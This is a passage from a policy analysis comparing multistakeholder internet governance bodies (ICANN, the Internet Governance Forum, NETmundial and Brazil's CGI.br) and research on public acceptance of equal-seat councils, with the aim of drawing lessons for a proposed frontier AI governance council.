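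ICANN has a quicker procedure, called reconsideration, which should end in a decision within 135 days. For urgent requests, the target is a recommendation within seven days of a complete filing. However, the board makes the final decision, even though the complaint is about the board itself or ICANN's staff.

### Two readings of the record

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) presents ICANN as a success for polycentric governance, in which several centres of authority each handle part of a problem. Harré matches ICANN to principles that political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew from communities that managed shared resources well. ICANN has clear boundaries between groups, lets affected parties help write the rules, and holds regular reviews. To Harré, the 2016 transfer shows that ICANN could also adapt when outside conditions changed.

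This short illustration compares ICANN's rules with a list but doesn't measure their results. One match is also loose, because Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions concerns users who break the rules, while Harré's example ends with the community removing the board. ICANN's breach notices and contract terminations would fit the principle better.

Still, the naming system has worked throughout ICANN's life, including the ten years since American oversight ended. Those ten years are the better evidence, because the American government could have intervened before 2016. In April 2025, Huston wrote that he expected national pressures to move internet governance back towards treaties and UN bodies. ICANN has since run a round with more than 1,600 applications, so the shift has not yet stopped its core work.

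Chatham House is more critical, finding that ICANN in practice gives "equivalency to all voices, no matter how radical or self-interested", and that its means of breaking a deadlock or asserting the public interest are underdeveloped. This can happen despite ICANN's unequal votes because most of the drafting takes place in working groups that look for consensus. A determined minority there can hold up an agreement long before the council votes.

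The dispute over access to registration data fits this criticism well, because the groups wanted incompatible things and nobody with authority chose between them for years. The criticism explains the rest of the timetable less well, since the basic privacy policy passed quickly and then took six years to implement.

Both readings can be right because they concern different tasks. Keeping the root running requires little new agreement because the list stays the same until someone approves a change. Making a rule that takes something from one group and gives it to another requires a great deal of agreement. ICANN's reliability in running the root is therefore poor evidence that a similar body could settle disputes over dangerous AI models.

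### How far the comparison with AI holds

| Feature | ICANN | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Point of control | One root that almost every network uses | No equivalent, since a model runs without a place on any shared list |
| Contracts | Standard contracts oblige companies to follow future policies | Developers have contracts with cloud companies and customers, but no safety body can enforce them |
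| Errors | Mostly reversible, since ICANN can remove a domain or move it to another operator | Developers can withdraw a model they host, but nobody can recall files that others have copied |
| Default outcome | A new domain stays out until ICANN adds it | In most places, a release goes ahead unless a government stops it |

The most serious difference between AI and domain names is that AI has no single point of control. A speaker from the Internet Governance Project finds proposals for global AI governance laughable for this reason. Everyone on the internet gains from using the same list of names, so even rivals have a reason to cooperate. AI developers and governments have no comparable reason to use one model or follow one set of rules, and their interests conflict on national security. Domain names were also new, and almost no government had authority over them when ICANN began, whereas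 powerful states and companies already have positions to defend in AI.

Computing capacity is the closest equivalent to the root because a few companies own most of it. A cloud company can cut off a developer that rents its machines, much as ICANN can remove a registry. But a developer that owns its chips can keep using them without anyone's permission, and copied model files can run on other people's machines. Control of computing capacity therefore gives an overseer some leverage over training and large-scale use, but less than ICANN has over a domain, which depends on the root every day.

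A governing body can tolerate more delay and error when the resulting harm is reversible. If ICANN gives a domain to the wrong company, the rightful applicant loses money, but ICANN can transfer the domain later. If ICANN takes ten years to prepare a new application round, applicants lose business. An AI council that took ten years to decide on a model that helps people make pathogens would act far too late, unless it could hold the model back in the meantime. This supports Vermeer's view that an internet-style arrangement suits low-risk AI better than AI that threatens broad harm.

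Bekele's article criticised Charles Mok, a member of ICANN's nominating committee. He replied in March 2026 that he does not consider ICANN a model for AI governance either. The lesson he takes from ICANN is that civil society took part from the beginning, however imperfectly, which he thinks has not happened with AI.

Several parts of ICANN's design could still carry over to an AI council, most usefully the contract clause that binds a company to rules not yet written. If governments made a similar clause a condition of a licence or a large purchase, the council could update its tests without asking each developer to sign again. The clause would need clear limits, as ICANN's does, or few developers would accept it. But if it excluded the most important terms, as ICANN's excludes prices, the council would have no say over them.

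The board's power to impose a temporary rule is also worth copying, for cases where a new model reveals a danger that the council's existing tests don't cover.

ICANN's voting rules are a poor guide for an AI council. Giving registries and registrars a joint veto makes sense when they have to run the system and most mistakes cost money. In an AI council, the same arrangement would let developers block any safety rule they disliked but give the public groups no way to block a rule that was too weak.

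ICANN's staff published their cost estimate for the registration data request system 16 months after the council had voted for the system. An AI council could also ask its staff to estimate a rule's cost, and the time needed to carry it out, before members vote. It should also give its review panel the power to suspend a disputed release and set a deadline for a new decision. If a ruling arrived after the files had spread, the winner would be left with even less than Bekele's company got.

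## Internet bodies where the groups met as equals

ICANN's groups have unequal votes, but their decisions bind companies. Other internet bodies came closer to treating the groups as equals, but most had no power to make binding decisions. Brazil's Internet Steering Committee is a partial exception because it controls a national domain and the income from it.

Much of this history goes back to the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which ended in Tunis in 2005 without settling who should make public policy for the internet. Its final text, the Tunis Agenda, called for an open forum where governments, companies and civil society could discuss the subject, and for "enhanced cooperation", a process that would let governments make international internet policy on an equal footing. Supporters of the forum mostly cared about equality between groups, while states that resented American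 influence wanted equality between governments.

### The Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum has met every year since 2006. Ministers, engineers, company staff and campaigners speak in the same sessions, and nobody votes on policy. The Tunis Agenda gave the forum no oversight role and made its work non-binding, so governments and companies can ignore what is said there.

An advisory group plans the Internet Governance Forum's annual meeting. The Forum's *The Multistakeholder Advisory Group, 2026* (2026) lists 40 members: 13 from governments and nine each from business, civil society and the technical community (the people and organisations that keep the network running). Academia has no category of its own. The UN Secretary-General appoints the members, who serve in a personal capacity, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Secretary-General Renews 2026 Internet Governance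 Forum Multistakeholder Advisory Group Membership*.

The Internet Governance Forum's Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) makes decisions about the forum itself. In 2026, for example, it chose four policy networks to work on particular topics, as the forum's *IGF MAG Approves Four Policy Networks for 2026* (2026) reports. The governments' extra seats on the group therefore matter much less than they would on a council that could stop a product launch.

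Even a body with so little power has trouble rotating its members. About a third of the advisory group should change each year, but the Internet Governance Forum's *MAG 2026 Members* (2026) explains that this cycle had become unbalanced, so nine people who had already served three terms in a row stayed for a fourth.

Governments had to renew the forum's mandate every five or ten years until they made it permanent in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), adopted on 17 December. They also gave the forum a continuing secretariat inside the UN and invited the Secretary-General to submit a proposal for funding it before the Assembly's session ended in September 2026.

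This review made the forum permanent but gave it no power to make decisions. Under the resolution, other UN bodies should take the forum's conclusions into account, and the forum should set up a dialogue among governments in which the other groups take part. Only states could adopt the resolution, although they are just one of the four groups that the forum treats more or less as equals. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* reports that they adopted it by consensus, though several delegations had serious reservations.

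### Two working groups on enhanced cooperation

Governments could not agree on what enhanced cooperation required, so the UN twice set up a working group to recommend an answer. UNCTAD's *Third meeting of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* describes the 2013–2014 group, which had 22 states and five members each from business, civil society, the technical and academic communities, and international organisations. The 2016–2018 group had the same structure, according to UNCTAD's *Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation on Public Policy Issues*. States held 52% of the places both times, so the other groups were equal to each other but not to governments. This inequality mattered less than it might have because both working groups sought general agreement.

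Neither found it. AfICTA, an African technology business alliance, blames the first failure on the single question of how governments could decide together on an equal footing about policy for critical internet resources such as domain names.

The second group met for 12 days over a 488-day period and received 37 written contributions. Its members disagreed mainly over whether the UN should create a new institution for internet policy. At the last meeting the chair, a Brazilian ambassador, produced a revised draft and members tried out compromise wording, partly in informal talks. They then gave up and submitted no recommendations. The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018) attributes this to the topic's "complexity and political sensitivity", as the chair of the first group had done.

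Hill (2018), a member of the second group, gives a more useful explanation in *Analysis Of The Working Group On Enhanced Cooperation On Public Policy Issues*, arguing that each camp preferred no report to the one it could have got. Supporters of the existing arrangements did not want the text to mention new institutions, while their opponents thought that leaving out such institutions would suggest that nothing new was needed.

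Hill is a civil society activist and clearly more sympathetic to the second camp. His account still fits the result, but it understates how much the deadlock favored one side. Without a report, the existing arrangements continued, so the camp that liked them got most of what it wanted. Hill also complains that some of the same states were meanwhile proposing internet rules at the World Trade Organization, which is far less open to outsiders. Members that could seek rules elsewhere had even less reason to compromise.

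Hill points out that UN practice would have allowed a report setting out both positions. An AI council could require its chair to publish such a report whenever talks fail, so that neither side could suppress the other's proposal. The 2025 resolution recalls the second group's work and reaffirms enhanced cooperation, but it doesn't settle the dispute over a new institution.

### NETmundial, from draft to applause

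In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures showed that American intelligence had targeted the phone of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. Brazil responded by announcing a global meeting on internet governance, NETmundial, which took place in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014. Its goal was to agree on a text, which the working groups had been unable to do.

*Extracting lessons from NETmundial* (Brown, Esterhuysen and Betancourt, 2016) reconstructs the process from committee records, interviews and a survey. An executive committee wrote the first draft of the text, and a high-level committee reviewed both that draft and the final version.

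| Group | Executive committee | High-level committee |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 4 | 13 |
| Business | 4 | 3 |
| Civil society | 4 | 3 |
| Academia | 3 | 3 |
| Technical community | 3 | 3 |
| International organisations | 1 | 2 |

Governments had four seats on the executive committee, which wrote the draft. These included late additions from Egypt and the European Commission that the organisers never clearly justified. Even with these additions, governments held only 21% of the committee's seats, compared with 48% on the committee that approved the final wording.

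The organisers collected 188 submissions in February and March. The executive committee then kept only paragraphs that all its members could accept and that seemed likely to win agreement in São Paulo, although it never published this rule. When the draft went online in April, 280 people made 1,370 comments on it in a week. Commenters chose their own stakeholder group and nobody checked who they were (NETmundial, 2014). The committee had one day to review the comments before the meeting opened.

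At the meeting, participants queued at four microphones: one for civil society, one for business, one for the technical community and academia, and one for governments and international organisations. The chair called on each in turn, then on remote participants. Every speaker, whether a minister or a student, had at most two minutes.

Each group queued at its own microphone, which gave the groups equal time regardless of their size. By one count there were 1,229 participants, of whom 38.5% came from governments and 14.4% from business, so about 470 officials shared one microphone and about 180 business people shared another. In NETmundial's *Closing Session* (2014), the meeting's chair instead reported more than 900 participants, only 19% of them from governments. The discrepancy mattered less because a group could not get more time by sending more people.

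The equality did not extend to the drafting. After each day's debate, small groups of chairs and advisers rewrote the text in a separate room. They were still working at about 11:45 on the first night, according to the transcript of NETmundial's *Working Session 4* (2014). Observers could watch the changes on a screen but weren't allowed to speak, and there was no translation.

The high-level committee then made several changes shortly before the closing session. Brown and colleagues trace each to a particular participant:

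- The United States had some text on mass surveillance removed.
- France had wording added that tied limits on the liability of internet companies to economic growth, which some participants read as a reference to enforcing copyright.
- ICANN weakened a passage on separating its policy work from its management of the root and related lists.
- Brazil restored a reference to the groups' "respective roles and responsibilities".

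Brazil's change bore directly on equality, because in UN texts that phrase usually implies that public policy belongs to governments. The Technology Liberation Front's *NETmundial wrap-up* (2014), an eyewitness report, recalls that participants had agreed to remove it to show that no group ranked above another. The writer was in the room when the final draft was approved and heard no announcement of the new sentence. The blog opposes most internet regulation, and its account differs from the other in blaming the United States, not France, for the weaker protection of internet companies. But both accounts describe important wording changing after the open debate had ended.

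At the closing session two people read the whole text aloud, and the chair asked the audience to adopt it by acclamation. He invited objections only after people had stood and applauded. Russia said that the committee had ignored its suggestions and that it would not consider implementing the principles. India had no mandate to accept many of the recommendations but did not want to block the text's adoption. Cuba also had reservations and wanted the UN to handle such matters. A speaker for several civil society groups was disappointed by the wording on surveillance and by the lack of support for net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike.

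Whether this was rough consensus is debatable. The term normally means that a chair has heard the objections and judged that few remain, but here the objections came after the text had passed. Intellectual Property Watch headlined its 2014 report *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than Rough Consensus*. Russia and India had both suggested that the organisers or the chair summarise the discussion instead of presenting an agreed statement.

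Civil society groups disagreed about how much they had won at NETmundial. *A Civil Society Perspective on NETmundial Final Outcome Document* (CircleID, 2014) praises the human rights principles but says campaigners were "out-lobbied" at the last minute. The Internet Governance Project considers such complaints beside the point because it sees rough parity between states and everyone else as the real achievement. The NETmundial statement, however, lists the meaning of "equal footing" among the subjects that need further discussion.

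NETmundial produced a text 197 days after Brazil announced the meeting, while the second working group spent more than twice as long without producing one. Brazil's control of the process helped because the organisers could invent procedures as they went along. The statement was also non-binding, so a dissatisfied government could object and change nothing. An AI council can't assume that objectors will accept its decision as easily when it would delay a valuable model.

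### The follow-ups

The NETmundial Initiative, launched in November 2014, was supposed to turn the statement into practical projects. Its founders were ICANN, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee and the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos.

The Initiative's planned council came close to the four-way equal model. The plan divided 20 of the 25 seats equally among governments, business, civil society, and a combined group of academics, technical experts and foundations, with one seat for each group in each of five world regions. The founders reserved the other five as permanent seats for themselves, the main technical organisations and the Internet Governance Forum's advisory group.

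Critics compared these seats to those of the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Internet Society, a leading technical non-profit, and some civil society groups refused to take part. The Initiative never had a clear task that other bodies weren't already doing, and it closed in 2016. The permanent seats were only a fifth of the total, but they made it look as if the founders would stay in charge however the other 20 members voted. Frontier AI developers that paid for a council and kept a few seats for themselves could expect a similar reaction.

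Brazil hosted a second meeting, NETmundial+10, in April 2024, which produced guidelines on how to run multi-stakeholder processes and avoided the policy disputes that had divided people ten years earlier. Renata Mielli of Brazil's Internet Steering Committee explained in Digital Watch's *Closing plenary* that the organising committee appointed two "pen holders" for each section of the text, who also moderated or reported on the session about it. The people revising a passage had therefore heard the debate on it. The General Assembly took note of the guidelines in its 2025 resolution, but this doesn't commit anyone to using them.

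### Brazil's Internet Steering Committee

The committee, known as CGI.br, dates from 1995. A 2003 presidential decree established its present form and introduced elections for the non-government seats.

| Group | Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ministries and agencies | 8 | The bodies themselves |
| State governments' science departments | 1 | Their national association |
| Internet expert | 1 | The federal government |
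| Business | 4 | Election |
| Civil society | 4 | Election |
| Scientific and technical community | 3 | Election |

Brown and colleagues count ten government seats and 11 others, which matches this table if the expert counts as a government member. Either way, the three elected groups have 11 of the 21 votes and could outvote the government if they all agreed. Companies have only four votes, so unlike registries and registrars at ICANN, they can't block a decision alone.

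Elected members serve three-year terms. Organisations register to vote within their own group, and each gets one vote whatever its size, so a large union counts the same as a small charity. Civil society and business groups must have existed for at least two years before they can register, which makes it harder to gain votes by setting up new organisations just before an election. The four business seats represent different parts of industry (internet providers, telecoms companies, equipment and software makers, and companies that use the internet), so a single dominant firm would struggle to fill all four.

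The committee gets its money from fees on more than five million .br domain names. A non-profit called NIC.br runs the registry and carries out the committee's decisions, and the committee's members make up NIC.br's general assembly. Unlike nearly every other body in this section, the committee doesn't have to ask a ministry or a company for a budget each year.

Some of its decisions have had practical effects. In 2009 it recommended that broadband providers close a network port that infected home computers were using to send spam. Providers, the telecoms regulator and consumer-protection bodies took until about the start of 2013 to finish the work, after which Brazil fell sharply in international rankings of spam sources. Also in 2009, the committee adopted ten principles for the internet, including privacy and net neutrality. These influenced the Marco Civil, Brazil's main internet law,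 which Rousseff signed at the opening of NETmundial.

The Marco Civil also gives the committee only an advisory role on exceptions to net neutrality. The government must consult the committee and the telecoms regulator, Anatel, before the president makes detailed rules on these exceptions, but the president can disregard their recommendations.

Governments and legislators have also tried to change the committee. In August 2017 the science and communications ministry opened a public consultation on the committee's membership and powers without first discussing the plan with its members. Civil society groups protested, and the 21 seats stayed as they were. A bill introduced in the Chamber of Deputies in 2024 would put the committee and its registry under the supervision of Anatel, which already has a seat on the committee. A decree sets the membership rules, so a president could rewrite them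 without a vote in Congress.

### Equality where little is at stake

| Body | Balance between groups | Mandate | If nobody agrees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Governance Forum | Nearly equal | Discuss | Nothing changes | Permanent since 2025, with no binding decisions |
| Enhanced-cooperation groups | States had 52% of places | Recommend policy to the UN | Existing arrangements continue | No recommendations, twice |
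| NETmundial 2014 | Equal speaking time, but states had 48% of the final committee | Agree on one non-binding statement | A summary or no statement | Statement passed over objections |
| NETmundial Initiative | Equal, apart from five permanent seats | Run joint projects | Groups stay away | Closed in 2016 |
| Brazil's committee | Government has nine or ten of 21 seats | Run .br and advise on policy | .br keeps working | Working registry, influence on law |

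The groups were closest to equal in discussion, and governments took a larger role as a text came closer to influencing policy. NETmundial shows this best because the shift happened within a single process over a few months. CircleID's *NETmundial Multistakeholder Statement Concludes Act One of 2014* (2014) doubted that governments, which can make and enforce laws, would be content to be equal stakeholders, and events since then give little reason to think they would.

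Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and these differ in many ways besides their powers. Brazil's committee is the main reason for caution, since it combines elected members with real resources. But its strongest powers concern a registry that everyone wants to keep running. It advises on contested policy, while the government or Congress makes the decisions.

What happens when members fail to agree also explains some results that the balance of seats doesn't. The enhanced-cooperation groups failed although nearly everyone had a place, because the defenders of the existing system lost nothing from deadlock. At NETmundial, by contrast, ending the meeting without a statement would have embarrassed Brazil.

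### Carrying the practice over to AI

Several people from these institutions want AI governance to draw on the institutions' experience. In *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, Komaitis (2023) draws three lessons from the internet's history: include all the groups, bring in poorer countries from the start and give civil society a voice. In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Kakkar, Pielemeier and Hickok (2026) complain that many leading participants in AI governance seem unfamiliar with this history or uninterested in it. They note that rich-country governments and technology companies were conspicuously overrepresented at the first AI safety summits, in 2023 and 2024.

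A session at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025 discussed the idea in more depth. According to Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), the most common objection was that AI is concentrated. Luca Belli, who co-chaired the session, contrasted the internet's open, decentralised design with AI's highly centralised one.

Alejandro Pisanty asked why OpenAI, Google or Meta would jointly agree to limit themselves, and preferred to apply existing rules on automated systems. William Drake, a longtime scholar of internet governance, questioned whether there was any real demand for international AI governance, and warned against assuming demand just because the technology and its problems exist. Another participant, Andrew Campling, thought social media offered better lessons than the internet's infrastructure, because its history shows what happens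 when safety duties come too late.

Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols and works for Google, disagreed that AI is purely centralised, arguing that users adapt a model to their own needs each time they use it. Users do adapt models this way, but that gives them no control over training or release. Mielli thought that principles such as freedom and interoperability could transfer to AI, but that net neutrality might not, because an AI system's output is never neutral.

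Pisanty's question is the hardest for supporters of an equal-seat AI council, and nothing in the history of internet governance answers it. Companies joined these bodies when membership required little of them, or when they needed something the body controlled, such as a domain name. The chance to speak at an open microphone gives an AI developer no comparable reason to accept a delay.

The UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, again leaves it unclear who is equal. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that the Dialogue gives every government an equal seat, while companies, academics and civil society take part in the discussions. The Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means helping countries develop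 their own AI skills and resources. Most other groups ranked safety first.

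## Whether equal seats make decisions more accepted

Surveys and experiments can show whether people accept the decisions of an equal-seat body, but whether they should is a matter for argument. People may reject a fair body's rulings because they dislike the outcome, or trust a badly designed body because they have never looked at how it works.

### Should people accept the decisions?

The argument for equal seats starts with people who have no other way to be heard. A nurse in Nairobi can't vote in the American elections that shape how the United States regulates its frontier AI developers. She can stop using a model, but that won't protect her from a pathogen that someone else makes with it. If people should have some say in decisions that seriously affect them, she should have one that neither states nor markets give her, and the holder of a civil society seat may be the only person who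 speaks for her. Jongen and Scholte (2021), in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, report that champions of multi-stakeholder bodies often call them more democratic, effective and fair than talks between governments.

The same article lists critics, including the governance researcher Harris Gleckman, who warn of capture by special interests and a lack of accountability. Many of them want more state oversight, or a return to decisions by governments alone.

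One democratic objection is that voters don't elect members such as charity directors and can't remove them as they can a government. Defenders can respond that public interest groups agree with the majority of citizens more often than companies and business associations do, according to research cited in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making* (Rasmussen and Reher, 2022). But that agreement doesn't give the public a way to remove the groups' representatives.

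Critics also object that regulated companies get a vote on their own regulation. Defenders reply that the companies know the technology and would hold only a quarter of the votes. But under a high voting threshold, a quarter of the votes is almost enough to block a decision. A compromise is to let a developer speak about its own model but not vote on it, much as nuclear operators attend France's local commissions without a vote. Its rivals could still vote, though, and might want to delay the model for commercial reasons.

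The most basic objection to equal seats is that political equality belongs to people, not sectors. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, 25,000 of whom work for AI developers, and its council gives five seats to each of four sectors, including industry and civil society. Industry would have one seat for every 5,000 employees, while civil society would have one for every 10 million adults. The shares also depend on how the founders define the sectors. If they split civil society into unions and charities and gave each a full share, the two together would have 40% of the votes instead of 25%, and industry would drop to 20%, even though nobody's interests had changed.

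Defenders can answer that legislatures don't always count people equally either, since each American state has two senators whatever its population. But the voters of each state choose those senators, while most civil society representatives aren't chosen by the people they represent.

A more modest defence is that equal seats ensure certain kinds of knowledge and interest are heard before someone with a public mandate decides, and aren't meant to reflect numbers of people. This defence works well for a council that drafts rules, gives advice, or makes rulings that a parliament can overturn. It works less well for a council that makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model, because the people at risk may have had no part in choosing any of its members.

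### What people around ICANN think

Jongen and Scholte interviewed 467 ICANN insiders in 2018 and 2019, plus 62 people active in internet governance elsewhere. They asked each person to rate their confidence in the way ICANN worked from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). Staff averaged 3.11 and board members 3.00. The stakeholder participants who develop its policies averaged 2.45, and the outsiders 2.18.

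Confidence varied much less between stakeholder groups. Academics averaged 2.79, government participants 2.58, the domain name industry 2.45 and civil society 2.39, and the differences were not statistically reliable. Confidence did not rise with voting power. Governments have no vote on ICANN's board, yet they were at least as confident as the registries and registrars, which can block a policy on their own.

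In a parallel survey, 860 leaders in politics, business, media, research and civil society around the world answered similar questions. On a scale from 0 to 3, ICANN averaged 1.7. The Forest Stewardship Council, whose three chambers have equal voting weight, averaged 1.6, and the Kimberley Process, where only governments decide, averaged 1.4. These bodies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of equal votes, but the scores show no sign of a large benefit. Half the leaders had no opinion of ICANN. Jongen and Scholte did not survey the general public because they judged that too few people had heard of ICANN.

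Jongen and Scholte (2022) used the same 467 insider interviews in a second article, *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, to ask whether perceived inequality lowers confidence. On a scale from 0 (none) to 3, participants saw large inequalities of influence between strong and weak English speakers (2.21) and between the global North and South (2.18), and smaller ones by race (1.36), age (1.28) and gender (1.13). Many found these inequalities troubling.

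Yet of the five inequalities, only the North-South gap was associated with lower confidence. Each extra point of perceived North-South inequality was associated with 37% lower odds of a higher confidence rating, while each extra point of satisfaction with ICANN's accountability was associated with odds about 3.6 times as high. When participants explained their confidence in their own words, fewer than 5% mentioned any of these inequalities.

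People who already trust ICANN may rate its accountability generously, so the link could run the other way. The sample also covered only people who had attended at least three of nine recent meetings, which leaves out anyone who gave up in frustration. And the questions were about inequality between kinds of people, not between stakeholder groups. Still, equal seats for government, industry, academia and civil society would do nothing to fix the one inequality that mattered, because all four groups could send people from rich countries. The Forest Stewardship Council addresses this problem directly by splitting each chamber between North and South.

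### What the public thinks about who takes part

Rasmussen and Reher ran the closest test of seat numbers. They showed 9,357 people in Britain, the United States and Germany short accounts of how a parliament had made decisions about tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and limits on sugar in drinks. The accounts varied at random. In some, parliament had invited equal numbers of business groups and "cause" groups (environmental or consumer organisations) to a hearing. In others, it had invited more of one type than the other, or neither. Participants then rated on a five-point scale whether the process was fair and democratic and took all relevant views into account.

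| Who was at the hearing | Rating compared with equal numbers |
|---|---|
| More cause groups than business groups | −0.33 |
| More business groups than cause groups | −0.49 |
| Neither | −0.95 |

Much of the benefit came from inviting both sides at all, and the rest came from inviting them in equal numbers. A hearing with a business majority still avoided about half the loss from inviting nobody, and one with a cause-group majority avoided about two-thirds.

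Participants objected more to business majorities because they thought business groups were richer and less representative of society. Those who saw the two types of group as similar in these respects hardly cared which one dominated. An AI council could face the same objection even though industry would hold only a quarter of its seats, because people might see a business majority if they learned that several academic members had taken company money.

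Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2010) found similar results in three experiments with students on policy for capturing and storing carbon dioxide. Participants trusted the decision maker more, and accepted the decision more readily, when different interest groups had equal opportunities to give their views. Rasmussen and Reher add that acceptance in these experiments fell by similar amounts whether industry or environmental groups dominated, so the public's greater suspicion of business may not hold everywhere.

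Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, found that changes in who takes part matter more than the arrangement itself. They recruited participants online and asked them about national delegations to climate talks. Gampfer (2013), in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, summarises three experiments without giving effect sizes:

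- Asked to fill a five-person delegation, most people divided the places about evenly between government and outside groups.
- One set of participants saw a delegation of officials only, and another saw one that also had an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. The two sets gave almost the same ratings for openness, representation and likely results.
- Participants who saw the mixed delegation and then learned that it would lose its outside members gave much lower ratings. Those who learned that an all-government delegation would gain such members gave higher ones.

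Participants in the third experiment saw both arrangements, so they would easily notice the difference. Most people never make that comparison in real life, but they might if a government took seats away. A council that gave civil society five seats and later cut the number to two could be less accepted than one that had started with two.

All these experiments dealt with invitations, chances to speak or places in a delegation. None varied how many votes each group held in a voting body, so they can't show that an equal four-way split would be more accepted than one with slightly fewer industry votes. The smaller penalty for cause-group majorities suggests that giving industry slightly fewer votes might reduce acceptance only slightly. It is safer to infer that people would object if a major side had no place, or if industry visibly outnumbered its critics. Both inferences rest partly on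 questions about car taxes and soft drinks, where mistakes would not be deadly.

Insiders and the public seem to differ, since inequality barely affected confidence among people who knew ICANN well but clearly affected strangers' ratings of a hearing. Part of the gap may come from the methods. Participants in an experiment judge immediately from one fact about who took part, while insiders can draw on years of experience. The two kinds of study also measured different inequalities. Most of the public would probably never learn how an AI council divided its seats unless a scandal put it in the news.

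### Procedure, results and critics

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) directly compared how procedure and results affect people's confidence in such organisations. The 2016 survey asked about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States about the UN's work on conflict and climate change and about the International Monetary Fund. Some participants first read a brief favourable statement about the organisation, for example that it held its meetings in public, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

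| What the statement described | Type | Gain in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Result | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.43 |
| Equal sharing of benefits | Result | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | Result | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.26 |

The three statements about results raised confidence by an average of 0.43 points and the three about procedure by 0.38, so neither set clearly mattered more. Equal say had the smallest effect of the six and was not statistically significant in any of the three policy fields taken separately. These organisations have states as members, so the finding may not apply to equality between stakeholder groups. But it suggests that founders who slow a council down or close its meetings to protect equal voting could lose more confidence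 than they gain.

In Rasmussen and Reher's data, people judged the process partly by whether they liked the decision. By the researchers' estimates, someone who strongly favoured the decision would rate the process about 0.65 points higher than someone who strongly opposed it, a larger gap than the penalty for a business majority. But participants still marked the process down for unequal numbers when the outnumbered side got the policy it wanted. When the groups had equal numbers, ratings were 0.23 points lower for a decision that pleased only business than for one that pleased both sides. When business had also outnumbered the other groups, the total drop was 0.85 points. Equal numbers therefore gave some protection to decisions that favoured industry, which a council would need whenever it approved a release that campaigners opposed.

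The objection that nobody elected the members also affects opinion, but the effect depends on who raises the objection. Neuner (2020), in *Public Opinion and the Legitimacy of Global Private Environmental Governance*, ran two experiments, with 503 and 1,012 American adults. Participants read about the Forest Stewardship Council and the International Organization for Standardization, which also sets environmental standards. About 60% of those who read a basic description favoured such bodies setting standards, and 10–12% were against.

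Learning that industry and campaign groups largely made the decisions without governments did not reliably lower support, but criticism did. In the first experiment, a statement that politicians and activists doubted the bodies' democratic legitimacy lowered support by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, attacks by journalists and by Democratic politicians each lowered it by about 0.06, while attacks by Republican politicians had no clear overall effect. People may therefore readily accept unelected rule-makers until someone they listen to objects.

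A council would struggle to answer such attacks itself. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (2020), an experiment with almost 10,000 people in three countries, found that messages from national governments and civil society groups changed opinion more than messages from the international organisations under discussion. An equal-seat council would include both governments and civil society groups. If these members defended a ruling they had voted against, they could increase public acceptance of it more than any press release would, but a public walkout would do comparable damage.

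Giving a council more power does not necessarily make it less accepted. *Does international pooling of authority affect the perceived legitimacy of global governance?* (Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi, 2017) tests this for global bodies with a survey experiment in Germany and the United States. It concludes that people responded to the perceived quality of procedures and results, not to the level of authority as such. If the same holds for AI, founders would have little reason to limit a council to an advisory role just to make it more accepted.

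### Whom Americans trust with AI

The evidence on AI is less direct. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle safeguards for AI. Nearly eight in ten also thought it urgent for the government to pursue regulation, so they seem to want public rules even though they don't much trust the people who would write them.

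On a four-way council, the two less trusted groups would hold half the seats. Taken alone, the survey results support adding academic seats or a strong technical staff rather than dividing seats equally. But respondents were asked about each institution separately, and someone who distrusts both ministers and companies might still trust a body in which each can block the other. Democrats and independents also trusted the federal government less than other respondents did, which Rose attributes to Republican control of Washington. If so, trust in the government's seats would shift with each election, and limiting the government to a quarter of the votes would make the council less vulnerable to those shifts.

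Rose wants the public to set priorities and experts to carry them out, and argues that participation rebuilds trust. Rose's evidence includes former minister Audrey Tang's account of Taiwan, where trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as the government introduced digital tools for consulting citizens. Taiwan also changed president in 2016 and contained the first wave of Covid-19 unusually well, so consultation alone can't explain the rise. Rose works for IBM and helped run public consultations at Meta, and therefore has a professional stake in the idea.

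### Would acceptance survive a catastrophe?

None of these experiments comes close to testing how a disaster would affect confidence in a council. A sentence about an organisation's performance moved confidence by about half a point out of ten, whereas a disaster would fill the news for months and leave many people grieving. Political scientists distinguish approval of particular decisions from a deeper confidence that can outlast bad decisions. A new council would have had little time to build that deeper confidence.

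The council would also struggle to earn credit for good results. Developers and their customers would complain when it wrongly held back a safe model, but nobody could be sure it had prevented any harm when it rightly held back a dangerous one. Acceptance would therefore have to rest mostly on procedure until the first disaster, after which people would reassess that procedure in light of the result.

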